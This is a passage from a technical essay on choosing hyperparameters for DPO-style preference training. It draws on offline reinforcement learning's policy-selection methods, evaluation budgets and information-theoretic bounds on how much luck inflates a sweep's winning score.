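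The probability of the chosen responses is another obvious candidate for choosing settings, since DPO often reduces it. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) tested it on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, using three losses and six settings of each. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. The best results came from models in the middle of the range, not from those with the highest probability for chosen responses or the widest gap between chosen and rejected ones. Higher probability went with better scores on two tests of factual recall, so it could help a team that cares mainly about facts.

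Shi and colleagues found a more promising signal in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. During DPO and IPO training, this entropy rose and then fell, often changing direction at about the same time as the win rate. They suggest stopping once it drops below a threshold. With the hinge loss, however, entropy kept rising even as quality declined, and the warning sign was a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. The right signal therefore depends on the loss, and a team would probably need to judge outputs from some runs to set the threshold.

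Training can also adjust β automatically. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates the effect of a slightly higher or lower β on each pair by combining the outputs of the current model and the reference model. The method lowers β for a pair if a lower value would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly, and raises β if a higher value would. This takes no sampling, but someone still has to choose the starting β and the size of the adjustment. The method also adjusts β to separate recorded pairs, which is not the same as writing better responses, and the evidence that it improves responses comes from judged benchmarks.

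A more ambitious idea is to estimate a new model's score from judgments of other models' responses. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) study several ways to do this in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*. One method weights each recorded judgment by the probability of the responses under the new model, divided by their probability under the model that wrote them. The estimate is correct on average, but the weights can be very large. If the new model makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more probable, its weight is about 17,000, and a few such responses can dominate the result. The method also requires the original model's probabilities, which users of borrowed datasets often lack.

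Alternatively, the team can train a reward model on the recorded judgments and use it to score the new model's responses. This avoids the large weights, but errors in the reward model carry over to the estimate. The team also has to sample from every candidate and score the samples, which is the hidden feedback it wanted to avoid. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) combines the two ideas by reweighting the recorded pairs to keep the reward model accurate as the language model changes, without new labels. A better reward model would make the scores more reliable, but the team would still need samples from every candidate to rank them.

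Bhargava and colleagues tested their estimators on 500 real prompts, each with seven recorded responses that they treated as the only possible answers. When they used pairs, the reward-model approach did well largely because the true value was close to 0.5 for most prompts, so always guessing 0.5 would also have done well. Predicting a win rate on open-ended text is much harder.

The 'cannot' in this section's title could be softened. Fixed pairs can eliminate broken runs and may shorten the list of candidates, but they are a poor guide to which remaining model is best. This gives the team with expensive experts a reason to use its few available judgments on a short list. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 35 billion parameters and a handful of datasets, so a better offline signal may well be possible. To be useful, it would have to identify good configurations for a new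 loss or dataset without first being calibrated on judged runs.

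## How offline reinforcement learning counts its evaluation budget

Researchers who train robots and other controllers from recorded data met this problem before language-model developers did. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward from one episode, or attempt at a task. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a log of past states, actions and rewards, without running it in the environment. The policy corresponds to a language model, and running it corresponds to sampling responses and having a judge score them.

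Trial runs in the real world can be expensive or dangerous. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, warn that testing poor settings on a real system could cause serious failures. They suggest tuning a water treatment plant's controller in a simulator learned from the plant's logs. But most offline research uses ready-made simulators, and researchers have usually chosen settings by running every trained policy in them. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this breaks the offline assumption, because a team that can't run policies during training often can't run them for tuning either.

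### Ranking policies from the log

Paine and colleagues propose training policies with many different settings, scoring each policy from the logged data alone, and running in the real environment only the few that score highest.

The score comes from a critic, a network that predicts how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onward. Averaging its predictions over the starting states in the log gives an estimate of the policy's return. Many offline algorithms train a critic anyway. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) instead trains a new critic for the finished policy, without changing the policy.

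To test these scores, Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of ten simulated tasks and ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value. They used three algorithms. Behavioral cloning imitates the recorded actions, much as SFT imitates demonstrations. Critic-regularized regression (CRR) also imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those the critic rates highly. D4PG maximizes the critic's prediction and does nothing to keep the policy near the recorded behavior.

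The critics from training overestimated returns on every task. On the hardest tasks, steering a humanoid body using camera images, they made D4PG look best when it was worst. FQE reduced the overestimation. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true values was above 0.9 (1 means identical rankings) on most tasks for behavioral cloning and CRR, but the correlation stayed low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Offline scores therefore worked best for policies that stayed close to the data. Chen and colleagues' ranking accuracy was likewise more informative about DPO models that stayed near the reference model.

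But a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good short list. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) illustrates this with two rankings of ten policies. The first reverses the order of the five best policies and gets the rest right, which gives a correlation of 0.76. The second puts the two best policies first and reverses the other eight, which gives a correlation of −0.02. A team that can run only two policies would find the best one with the second ranking, but only the fourth best with the first. Paine and colleagues also checked how far the best of the five top-ranked policies fell short of the best policy overall. For behavioral cloning and CRR, the shortfall was often close to zero.

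FQE has its own settings. Paine and colleagues kept the defaults of an existing implementation and left the choice of better ones as an open problem. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) object that such estimators generally need online tuning themselves, which would reintroduce the hidden feedback. They instead learn a set of simulators from the logged data, check that the simulators' uncertainty matches their errors, and pick the policy settings that do best in simulation. The simulated scores had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks, so a team would have had weaker guidance on the other ten.

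Researchers still use the 2020 workflow. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies when buses should wait at stops to keep their spacing even. It ranks policies by average critic value, then checks the ranking with 100 simulated episodes per policy. Some configurations learned nothing useful from the data.

### Counting deployed policies

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ask how algorithms compare when a team can run only B of its N trained policies. They call B the online evaluation budget. B is 1 in the strictest offline setting and N when a team runs every policy and reports the best.

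Suppose the team draws its B policies at random and keeps the best. If the N returns in ascending order are v₁ to v_N, then

expected best of B = Σ v_i · C(i − 1, B − 1) / C(N, B), summed from i = B to N,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that policy i is the best of those drawn, which requires the other B − 1 to come from the i − 1 policies below it. A team that has already scored all N policies can calculate this for every budget without further experiments.

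Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the idea to another group's published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

| Algorithm | N | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 15 | All N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 3 | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | – | 2179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2603 | 2832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1475 | 1833 | 1996 | 2096 | 2316 | 2507 | 2507 |
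| BCQ | 12 | 1325 | 1605 | 1742 | 1826 | 1986 | – | 2062 |
| CRR | 12 | 1013 | 1339 | 1477 | 1545 | 1636 | – | 1668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1148 | 1318 | 1439 | 1691 | – | 1795 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 46 | 63 | 78 |

A paper would normally report the last column, where CQL (conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the log) beats behavioral cloning by 2832 to 2179. But behavioral cloning leads when the team can run only one, two or three policies. Even at B = 4, when behavioral cloning has only three policies to try, its best return of 2179 is slightly above CQL's 2161.

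Kurenkov and Kolesnikov don't list the three returns behind the behavioral-cloning row, but the row's averages imply values near 1390, 1813 and 2179. One random draw gives 1794 on average. Two draws can produce three different pairs. The best return is 2179 in two of them and 1813 in the third, so the average best return is (2179 + 2179 + 1813) / 3 = 2057. With three draws, the team always finds the policy that returns 2179.

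This calculation draws policies without replacement, which reproduces Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's table. The estimator they derive allows repeats and would give 1969 and 2055 for two and three draws, which doesn't match the table. Their final formula also contains an extra factor of 1/N that doesn't follow from the line before it.

CQL leads in the last column partly because it was tuned more than behavioral cloning, with its best policy chosen from 30 instead of three. The order of CRR and BREMEN also depends on the budget, with CRR ahead at B = 4 and behind at B = 8. A large budget doesn't make up for a poor algorithm, though, since MOPO also had 30 trials and never scored above 78.

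In further experiments on stock trading, energy management and industrial control, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave three algorithms equal search budgets. Behavioral cloning remained competitive with the two more elaborate algorithms when the team could run only a few policies. The best way to choose which policies to run also depended on the budget. At small budgets, choosing at random sometimes did as well as using any offline score.

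Such a curve shows the performance of a typical configuration at its left end and of the best one at its right end. The difference matters for DPO too. Mahadik and colleagues' worst configurations fell below the SFT model, so a team that could evaluate only one DPO model would take a risk that it could avoid by keeping the SFT model.

### Counting noisy episodes

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count policies and assume that running one reveals its true value, but a single episode gives only a noisy measurement. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, therefore count individual episodes. Their method starts from an FQE estimate for every policy, runs one policy for one episode, updates the estimates and chooses the next policy to run. Policies that take similar actions in the recorded states tend to have similar returns, so each episode also helps estimate the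 returns of policies that haven't been run. Across three groups of simulated tasks, the method soon found better policies than FQE alone or online runs without the offline estimates.

Jackson and colleagues include noisy episodes in a standard method for comparing algorithms. They first distinguish four settings that researchers have all called offline reinforcement learning, each with a rough equivalent in preference training.

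| Setting | Before deployment | After deployment | Equivalent with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero-shot | Train one policy, with no trial runs | No changes | Fix the settings in advance, train one model and release it |
| 2a. Selection before deployment | Train several policies and use a limited number of runs to pick one | No changes | Judge samples from several models and release the best |
| 2b. Selection after deployment | Train several policies, with no trial runs | Switch between policies according to their results | Switch between released models according to user feedback |
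| 3. Offline-to-online | Train one policy, with limited trial runs | Fine-tune it on new data | Continue with online training |

The undocumented tuning that Jackson and colleagues criticize belongs to setting 2a, as does the selection loop around DPO. In their own procedure, they count the runs and follow their rule that each hyperparameter has a fixed range. For every algorithm and dataset, they train 20 policies with hyperparameters drawn at random from those ranges and record the returns of many episodes from each policy.

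They then simulate a team tuning the algorithm. Each simulation draws eight of the 20 policies and uses a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials among uncertain options, to choose which to test. At each step, the bandit picks the policy with the highest average return so far plus a bonus that is larger for policies with few trials. It then receives the return of one recorded episode from that policy. After any number of episodes, the researchers can look up the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the results against the number of episodes.

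None of the ten algorithms did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC, which combines a critic with a penalty for departing from recorded actions, was best at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL, which learns only from actions in the log, was best on four. Three algorithms that train on a learned simulator never ranked above sixth or beat behavioral cloning on any dataset outside locomotion. The papers that introduced those three had tested them only on locomotion.

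Jackson and colleagues also combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new algorithm, TD3-AWR. Its curve lay above ReBRAC's at every budget on six of the nine datasets and below it on one. A lead at every budget is much stronger evidence than a lead at one unstated budget. But the researchers chose to combine ReBRAC and IQL because of those algorithms' results on the same nine datasets, and the curves don't include that use of evaluation feedback.

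### When more evaluation makes the choice worse

Some of the curves dip, which means the team picks a worse policy after running a few more episodes. Jackson and colleagues traced one dip, for ReBRAC on a Hopper dataset, to what they call distractor policies. These have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum, so a single lucky episode can rank them first.

In an invented example, six steady policies always score 80, and two erratic ones score 100 in 30% of episodes and 50 in the rest, for an average of 65. Picking one of the eight at random gives an expected score of 76.25. If a team instead runs each policy once and keeps the highest scorer, it has a 51% chance of picking an erratic policy that happened to score 100. The expected true value of the chosen policy is then 0.51 × 65 + 0.49 × 80 = 72.35, which is worse than picking at random. Running more episodes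 per policy fixes this. After ten episodes, an erratic policy's average exceeds 80 only about 1% of the time.

Adding candidates makes the problem worse because each new distractor could have a lucky episode. In Jackson and colleagues' simulations, the dip deepened as the number of policies grew. They conclude that a team should limit the number of policies it tunes over based on how many episodes it can run.

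Language models judged only by wins and losses are safer in this respect. The model with the higher true win rate is by definition more likely to win on a randomly drawn prompt, so one verdict can mislead but can't systematically favor the worse model. Distractors can still appear when the judge gives graded scores, such as a reward model's numbers or marks out of ten, because a model that is occasionally brilliant but often mediocre could win a small test.

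Fellows and colleagues also used the bandit to measure how much online interaction offline selection saves. They tuned ReBRAC with their learned simulators and counted the online samples the bandit needed to match the result. The bandit needed between 5,000 and 36,000 samples on four datasets and did not match the result within the tested budget on a fifth. A similar figure for DPO would be the number of judged responses a team needs to match a selection rule based only on fixed pairs. If that rule is held-out loss, the number would probably be small, because held-out loss ranked Mahadik and colleagues' configurations poorly.

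### Selection or further training

A team with a limited budget for online interaction could use it to choose among policies, or it could pick one policy using an offline estimate and use the whole budget to train that policy further. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the two uses in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*. They trained 16 candidate policies on each of 16 datasets for simulated walking and running robots, then allowed a fixed number of steps in the simulator, where a full episode takes 1,000 steps.

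| Use of the budget | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: take the policy with the best offline estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Selection: run all 16 policies and keep the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuning: train the policy with the best offline estimate | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Adaptive mix of selection and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

On this scale, 0 is random behavior and 100 is the best policy obtainable by fine-tuning any candidate within the budget. The larger budget makes that best policy better, so policies without fine-tuning score slightly lower.

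Selection helped far more than fine-tuning at both budgets. The smaller budget allows about ten full episodes per candidate, which was enough to come within half a point of the 79.0 that always picking the true best candidate would have scored. In this case, online evaluation accounts for a gain of about 47 points over the offline estimate, with no online weight updates. A paper that credited this gain to the offline algorithm would be misattributing it.

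The comparison somewhat disadvantages fine-tuning, which had to start from the policy ranked highest by the unreliable offline estimate. Fine-tuning could also make a policy worse. On one dataset for a two-legged robot, it lowered the score from 22.7 to 6.1, while selection found a candidate that scored 100. But selection can't help when every candidate is bad. With Hopper data from random behavior, selection reached only 3.8, while fine-tuning reached 57.6.

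The adaptive method fine-tunes one policy briefly, evaluates it, and forecasts how much further it could improve. It switches to another candidate if that candidate has a higher optimistic forecast. This avoids using the whole budget on a policy that has stopped improving, or endlessly testing candidates that are all poor.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), reports the opposite ranking of the two simple strategies. With a million steps and a broader set of tasks, the best candidate without fine-tuning averaged 28.6, while fine-tuning a randomly chosen candidate averaged 64.3. An adaptive mix again did best, at 82.3. The larger budget explains only part of the reversal, because many of the starting policies were also much weaker. In the maze tasks, fine-tuning beat selection by a wide margin even with a smaller budget.

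These experiments count evaluation and training against the same budget. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online RL Subroutines* (2025) does this too, deducting 50,000 steps from the interaction budget for each validation. Comparisons of offline and online preference training could follow the same rule by counting every response that a judge scores, whether the score updates the weights or only helps to choose a checkpoint. DPO candidates usually start from a competent SFT model, so they probably resemble the candidates in the May experiments more than those in the cases where every candidate failed. This is a guess based on robotics results and would need to be tested in preference training.

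### What changes with language models

These reporting methods carry over to preference training almost unchanged. A team that has scored every model in a DPO sweep, as the Apertus team did, can calculate the expected best score for every smaller budget without training or scoring more models. Some studies of DPO variants already give each loss the same number of configurations, which in effect compares the losses at a single budget. Plotting the expected best score at every budget would also help readers with less money than the original team, but each model's score must be reliable, or part of the curve's rise will be due to luck.

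Preference training has a different reason for limiting evaluation. Sampling text from an unreleased model in a private test takes few resources and damages nothing, so there is rarely a practical reason to leave a trained model unsampled. Teams run short of reliable judgments of those samples, especially when the judgments require experts.

In a simulator, the environment supplies the reward that defines success, so averaging over more episodes gives a more accurate estimate of the true value. A language-model judge only approximates the preferences of the people who matter. Collecting more of its judgments reduces random error but doesn't remove biases, such as favoring long answers. A budget curve based on such a judge could therefore keep rising after human readers stopped seeing any improvement. However, language-model researchers can store their samples and have a better judge score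 them later, which lets them check an old selection without generating new samples.

The number of trained models doesn't fully measure the evaluation budget. Suppose a medical team can collect 400 expert verdicts. It could compare four models on 100 prompts each, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points per win rate when the true rate is near 50%. Or it could compare 20 models on 20 prompts each, with a standard error of about 11 points. A search over 20 models is more likely to include an excellent one, but the larger error makes that model harder to identify. For readers to compare the two searches, the team would have to report how many models it tested, how many verdicts each received and who gave them.

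## How much a selection step can contribute

The number of models and verdicts tells readers how large a search was, but not how much it improved the published model. A sweep of 24 configurations is a realistic test case. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight offline losses, and for most of them they tried at least six values of β with four learning rates. (For DPO and IPO on Llama models they skipped the lowest rate, which left 18 runs each.)

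Picking the best of 24 runs uses a fairly large number of judged responses but conveys very few bits of information. Neither count predicts how many benchmark points the choice adds.

### Judged responses and bits

If each of the 24 models in the sweep answers AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the judge evaluates 19,320 responses. The online runs of Tang and colleagues took 4,000 training steps with 32 judged pairs per step, or 128,000 pairs. That is 6.6 times as many judgments as in the sweep and about 13 times as many new responses, since each pair contains two responses.

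A larger sweep could close this gap. At Tang and colleagues' 2,048 prompts per evaluation, 63 evaluations would use more verdicts than one online run. The offline settings they list allow 18 combinations, so judging four checkpoints from each would take 72 evaluations. Their evaluation verdicts were also more accurate than the online run's, because they came from the golden model rather than the smaller proxy.

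But online training uses each judged pair to adjust the weights, while a sweep averages 805 verdicts into one score per model and uses the 24 scores only to pick a winner. Anyone who had the 24 models could identify the published one from its position in the list, which takes at most

log₂ N = log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits.

The 128,000 verdicts in the online run could carry up to 128,000 bits, about 28,000 times as many. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) count the information in reinforcement learning the same way in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. A reward of 0 or 1 supplies at most one bit per sampled response, and without the reward the response contains no useful signal about the task. These are upper limits because an easily predicted verdict carries less than one bit.

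An adaptive search can use more bits of feedback with the same number of models. Suppose a team trains eight models, builds the next eight on the winner, and does this once more. It has trained 24 models, but there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of winners, which makes 9 bits. The numbers of possible outcomes multiply across steps, so the bits add. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves statistical guarantees from this kind of count.

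The 9-bit figure applies if only the identity of each winner influences the next round. A team that studies the scores can learn more. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits, so 24 scores could carry about 240 bits. The agents in the Athanor project saw every graded answer. With that much access, 19,320 win-or-lose verdicts could carry up to 19,320 bits into later rounds, one per response.

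### Splitting the winner's lead

The gain in benchmark points depends on how much the runs really differ and how noisy the benchmark is. Let qᵢ be the true quality of run i, meaning the win rate it would reach on an unlimited supply of new prompts. Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve across runs, with mean μ and standard deviation t. The benchmark adds an independent error eᵢ with mean zero and standard deviation s, so the team sees

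xᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ.

The observed scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). Let m be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.95 for 24 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's expected lead over the average run is therefore

m · √(t² + s²).

Part of this lead is luck. Given a run's observed score x, the best estimate of its true quality is

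μ + (x − μ) · t² / (t² + s²).

The fraction t² / (t² + s²) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. The same estimate holds for the winner, because the team chose it by its score alone and the other runs' scores contain no information about its error. Multiplying the winner's lead by the fraction gives the real gain, and the rest is illusory:

real gain = m · t² / √(t² + s²)

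illusory gain = m · s² / √(t² + s²)

With t = 2 points, s = 1.5 points and 24 runs, the winner scores about 4.9 points above the average run. About 3.1 points of that lead are real and about 1.8 are luck.

The score is overstated by 1.8 points. The 3.1 points are a real gain, but the team misattributes them if it credits them to its offline loss. The formula compares the winner with an average run, and a team with good defaults would start from a better-than-average run. If its default configuration is 2 points above average, the judged samples contributed only 1.1 of the 3.1 points.

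This calculation treats the gain from a lucky random seed as a real improvement, because the published weights keep it and the model does better on new prompts too. Someone who repeats the recipe with another seed may not get the same gain, which matters if the paper's claim is about the method.

Noise shared by all the runs doesn't affect which run is chosen. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually hard prompts that lower every model's score by 2 points, the order stays the same. The shared error still affects the published score, but selection doesn't push that error upward. So s should include only the errors that differ between runs, such as luck in sampling responses or an accidental match between one model and these particular prompts.

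Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors that give a rough idea of realistic values of s. For their 8-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2, the standard errors are about 0.8 points for the length-controlled win rate and 1.2 to 1.3 points for the raw win rate. These probably overstate s, because they include some variation in prompt difficulty that all the runs share.

The spread between runs is harder to find, but the paper gives the best length-controlled score for each loss and the average of the top three. The best run beat the top-three average by 0.66 points for DPO, 1.11 for IPO and 2.58 for ORPO, a loss that needs no reference model. If the scores were normally distributed, these gaps would imply standard deviations of about 1.6, 2.7 and 6.7 points. Estimates from three runs are very rough, but a t of 2 is plausible for some losses and too low for others.

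The result changes a great deal within a plausible range:

| 24 runs | t | s | Rise in score | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally good | 0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Small differences | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| The example | 2 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Less noise | 2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Large differences | 5 | 1.5 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

Each row involves the same 19,320 judged responses and at most 4.6 bits, but the real gain ranges from zero to more than nine points. A rise of 3 points after a sweep is weak evidence of improvement, as the first two rows show, because 24 equally good models would produce almost the same rise with s = 1.5.

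### A limit on luck

The number of bits doesn't determine the real gain, but it does limit the luck. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that

expected luck ≤ s · √(2 · I),

where I is the mutual information between the noisy scores and the choice of run. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the true qualities are fixed and only the noise varies, so I measures how strongly the noise influences the choice. The formula uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

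The proof treats luck as a shift in a probability distribution. Before the evaluation, a run's error averages zero. When that run wins, its error has a higher average, Δ. For Gaussian noise, this shift requires a KL divergence of at least Δ² / (2s²). The average of these divergences over the possible winners is at most I. The average of Δ² is therefore at most 2s²I, and the average of Δ is at most s√(2I).

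For a choice among 24 runs, I is at most log 24, or 3.18 nats. With s = 1.5, the bound is

1.5 × √(2 × 3.18) ≈ 3.8 points.

The luck in the example was 1.8 points, less than half of the bound, partly because the bound is loose for small sweeps. Even if all the runs were equally good, the luck would be only 2.9 points. Russo and Zou note that the bound becomes exact for equally good runs as the number of runs grows.

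The other reason is that real differences make the choice more predictable. If only four of the 24 runs had a realistic chance of winning, and their chances were equal, the information would be log 4 and the bound would fall to 2.5 points. Russo and Zou simulated this effect with 1,000 candidates, only one of which had a real advantage. As they raised that advantage from one to four standard deviations of the noise, both the information and the contribution of luck fell.

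Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extend the result to a form that doesn't require an estimate of s. If each verdict lies between 0 and 1 and the benchmark has n independently drawn prompts, the expected luck is at most

√( I / (2n) ).

For 24 models and 805 prompts, the bound is 4.4 percentage points. It is higher than 3.8 because it allows for the noisiest possible verdicts. To guarantee by this bound that luck adds less than one point, a team would need about 16,000 prompts.

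Both bounds also cover adaptive searches, because the information from successive rounds adds up. Three rounds of eight runs can use 9 bits (6.2 nats), which raises the Russo–Zou bound from 3.8 to 5.3 points when s = 1.5. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews such results, in which limiting what earlier analyses reveal also limits the bias in later ones.

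If a team selects on one set of prompts and reports the score on an independent set, the noise in the reported score doesn't affect the choice, so I and the expected luck are both zero. The real gain from selection remains, as does any misattribution of it. A fresh test set therefore corrects an overstated score but doesn't make the procedure offline.

### Choosing responses and choosing models

Best-of-n sampling and a sweep of n runs both use a judge to pick a winner, but they are quite different operations. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Researchers often measure the effect of best-of-n sampling with a formula in log n, but that formula doesn't automatically apply to a sweep.

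The formula comes from ranking all possible responses by reward. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, so that a single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from a single random draw is the average log of that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, so

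KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 24 this is 2.2 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n sampling returns the good answer almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each possible response is very improbable, as with long answers. At n = 24 its error is at most 1,104 times the probability of the most likely response.

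Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n sampling beats a single response from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time when scored by the reward model used for selection. At n = 24 this is 96%. If there are no ties, the single response and the 24 candidates are equally likely to score highest, so the single response wins only 1 time in 25.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the KL bound to other measures of divergence. The bound on KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the best-of-n version, is n − 1 − log n, or 19.8 nats at n = 24. It is this large because best-of-24 sampling returns a response from the worse half of the ranking only if all 24 draws come from that half, a chance of about 1 in 17 million.

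Picking one of 24 trained models is a single choice, and that model's responses are used for every prompt, including those on which another run did better. Best-of-24 sampling on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts needs the same number of judged responses, 19,320, but it involves a separate choice for each prompt, and together these choices can use about 3,700 bits of information.

A model's responses to one prompt usually vary far more in quality than the averages of 24 similar models do. This is why best-of-n sampling can win 96% of comparisons with its starting model when the reward model is the judge, while a sweep may gain only 3 points. But best-of-n sampling has to generate and score new responses for every new prompt. The sweep needs no more judging once the team has picked a model, and the real part of its gain carries over to new prompts of the same kind.

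The KL formula has a counterpart for sweeps. If a team draws 24 configurations at random and keeps the best, the distribution over published models differs from the distribution over randomly trained ones by a KL divergence of at most 2.2 nats. This does not limit how far the selected model's text has moved from the reference model's.

### Can a few bits matter?

A selection step that supplies only 4.6 bits can still matter a great deal when the candidate models are very different. For example, a single bit is enough to reject a DPO run that has fallen below its SFT starting point. In a sense, the selection step teaches the model nothing, since the selected model learned everything it knows before the judge saw its responses.

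Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β parameter to ASFT, an offline loss whose original version is equivalent to setting β to 1. They tried 11 values on a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter model. Choosing among 11 values takes at most 3.5 bits of information, yet it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points over the best run with β = 1. Luck can't explain much of this gain, because a win rate measured on 500 summaries has a standard error of at most 2.2 points. For ORPO, choosing among six values of β added 7.0 points. On AlpacaEval 2, with an 8-billion-parameter model, tuning β added 8.27 points for ASFT and 3.46 for ORPO.

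Small weight updates can also have large effects. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter model, an update of 208 bits, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training a single number still raised accuracy by about 4 points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same compression to bound how much a model can overfit, much as the number of bits bounds how much luck can contribute to the result of a sweep.

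The 208 bits measure only the size of the finished update. To find it, Morris and colleagues scored 90,000 responses (four for each of 7,500 problems, in each of three passes). They also tried seven learning rates for each update size and kept the best, so a selection step contributed to these results too. The experiment shows that a short instruction can greatly change what a capable model does, but not that a selection step with the same number of bits would find an equally good instruction.

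### Why the gain levels off

The opposite worry is that a team with enough computing power could raise its score indefinitely by training more models. Under the bell-curve assumption the gain does keep growing, but very slowly. The expected maximum m is always below √(2 log N) and approaches it for large N, so both the real gain and the luck grow roughly as the square root of log N. With t = 2 and s = 1.5:

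| Runs | Judged responses | Maximum bits | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,610 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 6,440 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 19,320 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 80,500 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 805,000 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

Increasing the sweep from 100 runs to 1,000 requires 724,500 more judged responses and adds 1.2 points of real improvement. The largest sweep uses more than six times as many judgments as Tang and colleagues' online run, but the final choice of one run conveys only 10 bits of information.

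Luck makes up 36% of the rise in every row. More runs don't reduce this share, but more prompts do. A benchmark with four times as many prompts would halve s, if the errors on different prompts are independent. For 24 runs, the real gain would then rise from 3.1 to 3.6 points and the luck would fall from 1.8 to 0.5. Using the same number of verdicts for 96 runs on the original 805 prompts would give a real gain of 4.0 points and 2.2 points of luck. The second option yields a slightly better model but a much less accurate estimate of its quality, and it requires training 72 more models.

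Selection also can't produce a model better than the best one in the sweep. With t = 2, the best of 24 runs is on average 3.9 points above the mean, and selecting with a perfectly accurate judge would gain all 3.9 points. Expected-performance curves like those used in offline reinforcement learning describe this noise-free case. In a real grid, the best run may be closer to the mean than a bell curve suggests, because many settings near the best one often perform about equally well.

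Adaptive searches can find better candidates than the original list contained, since each round creates new ones. Suppose every round trains eight variations of the last winner, and their true quality again varies by 2 points around that winner's. With fresh noise in each round, three rounds gain about 6.8 real points, compared with 3.1 for a single round of 24 candidates. The final winner's score includes only 1.3 points of luck, although it would include more if the variations inherited an earlier winner's accidental match with the prompts.

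This case is optimistic because it assumes that each winner is as easy to improve as the one before, whereas the improvements would probably shrink as the settings approached their best values. Even so, two teams that each trained 24 models and judged 19,320 responses could have gained very different amounts from the judge's feedback.

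## When a reused benchmark overstates the winner

Adaptive searches, in which people choose what to try next after seeing earlier results on the same data, can also inflate scores faster than a choice from a fixed list. Adaptive data analysis is the branch of statistics that studies this problem. In its worst cases, a benchmark soon becomes useless. Studies of heavily reused benchmarks have mostly found milder effects, but almost all of them looked at tasks with fixed answers and no judge.

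### Fixed lists and adaptive searches

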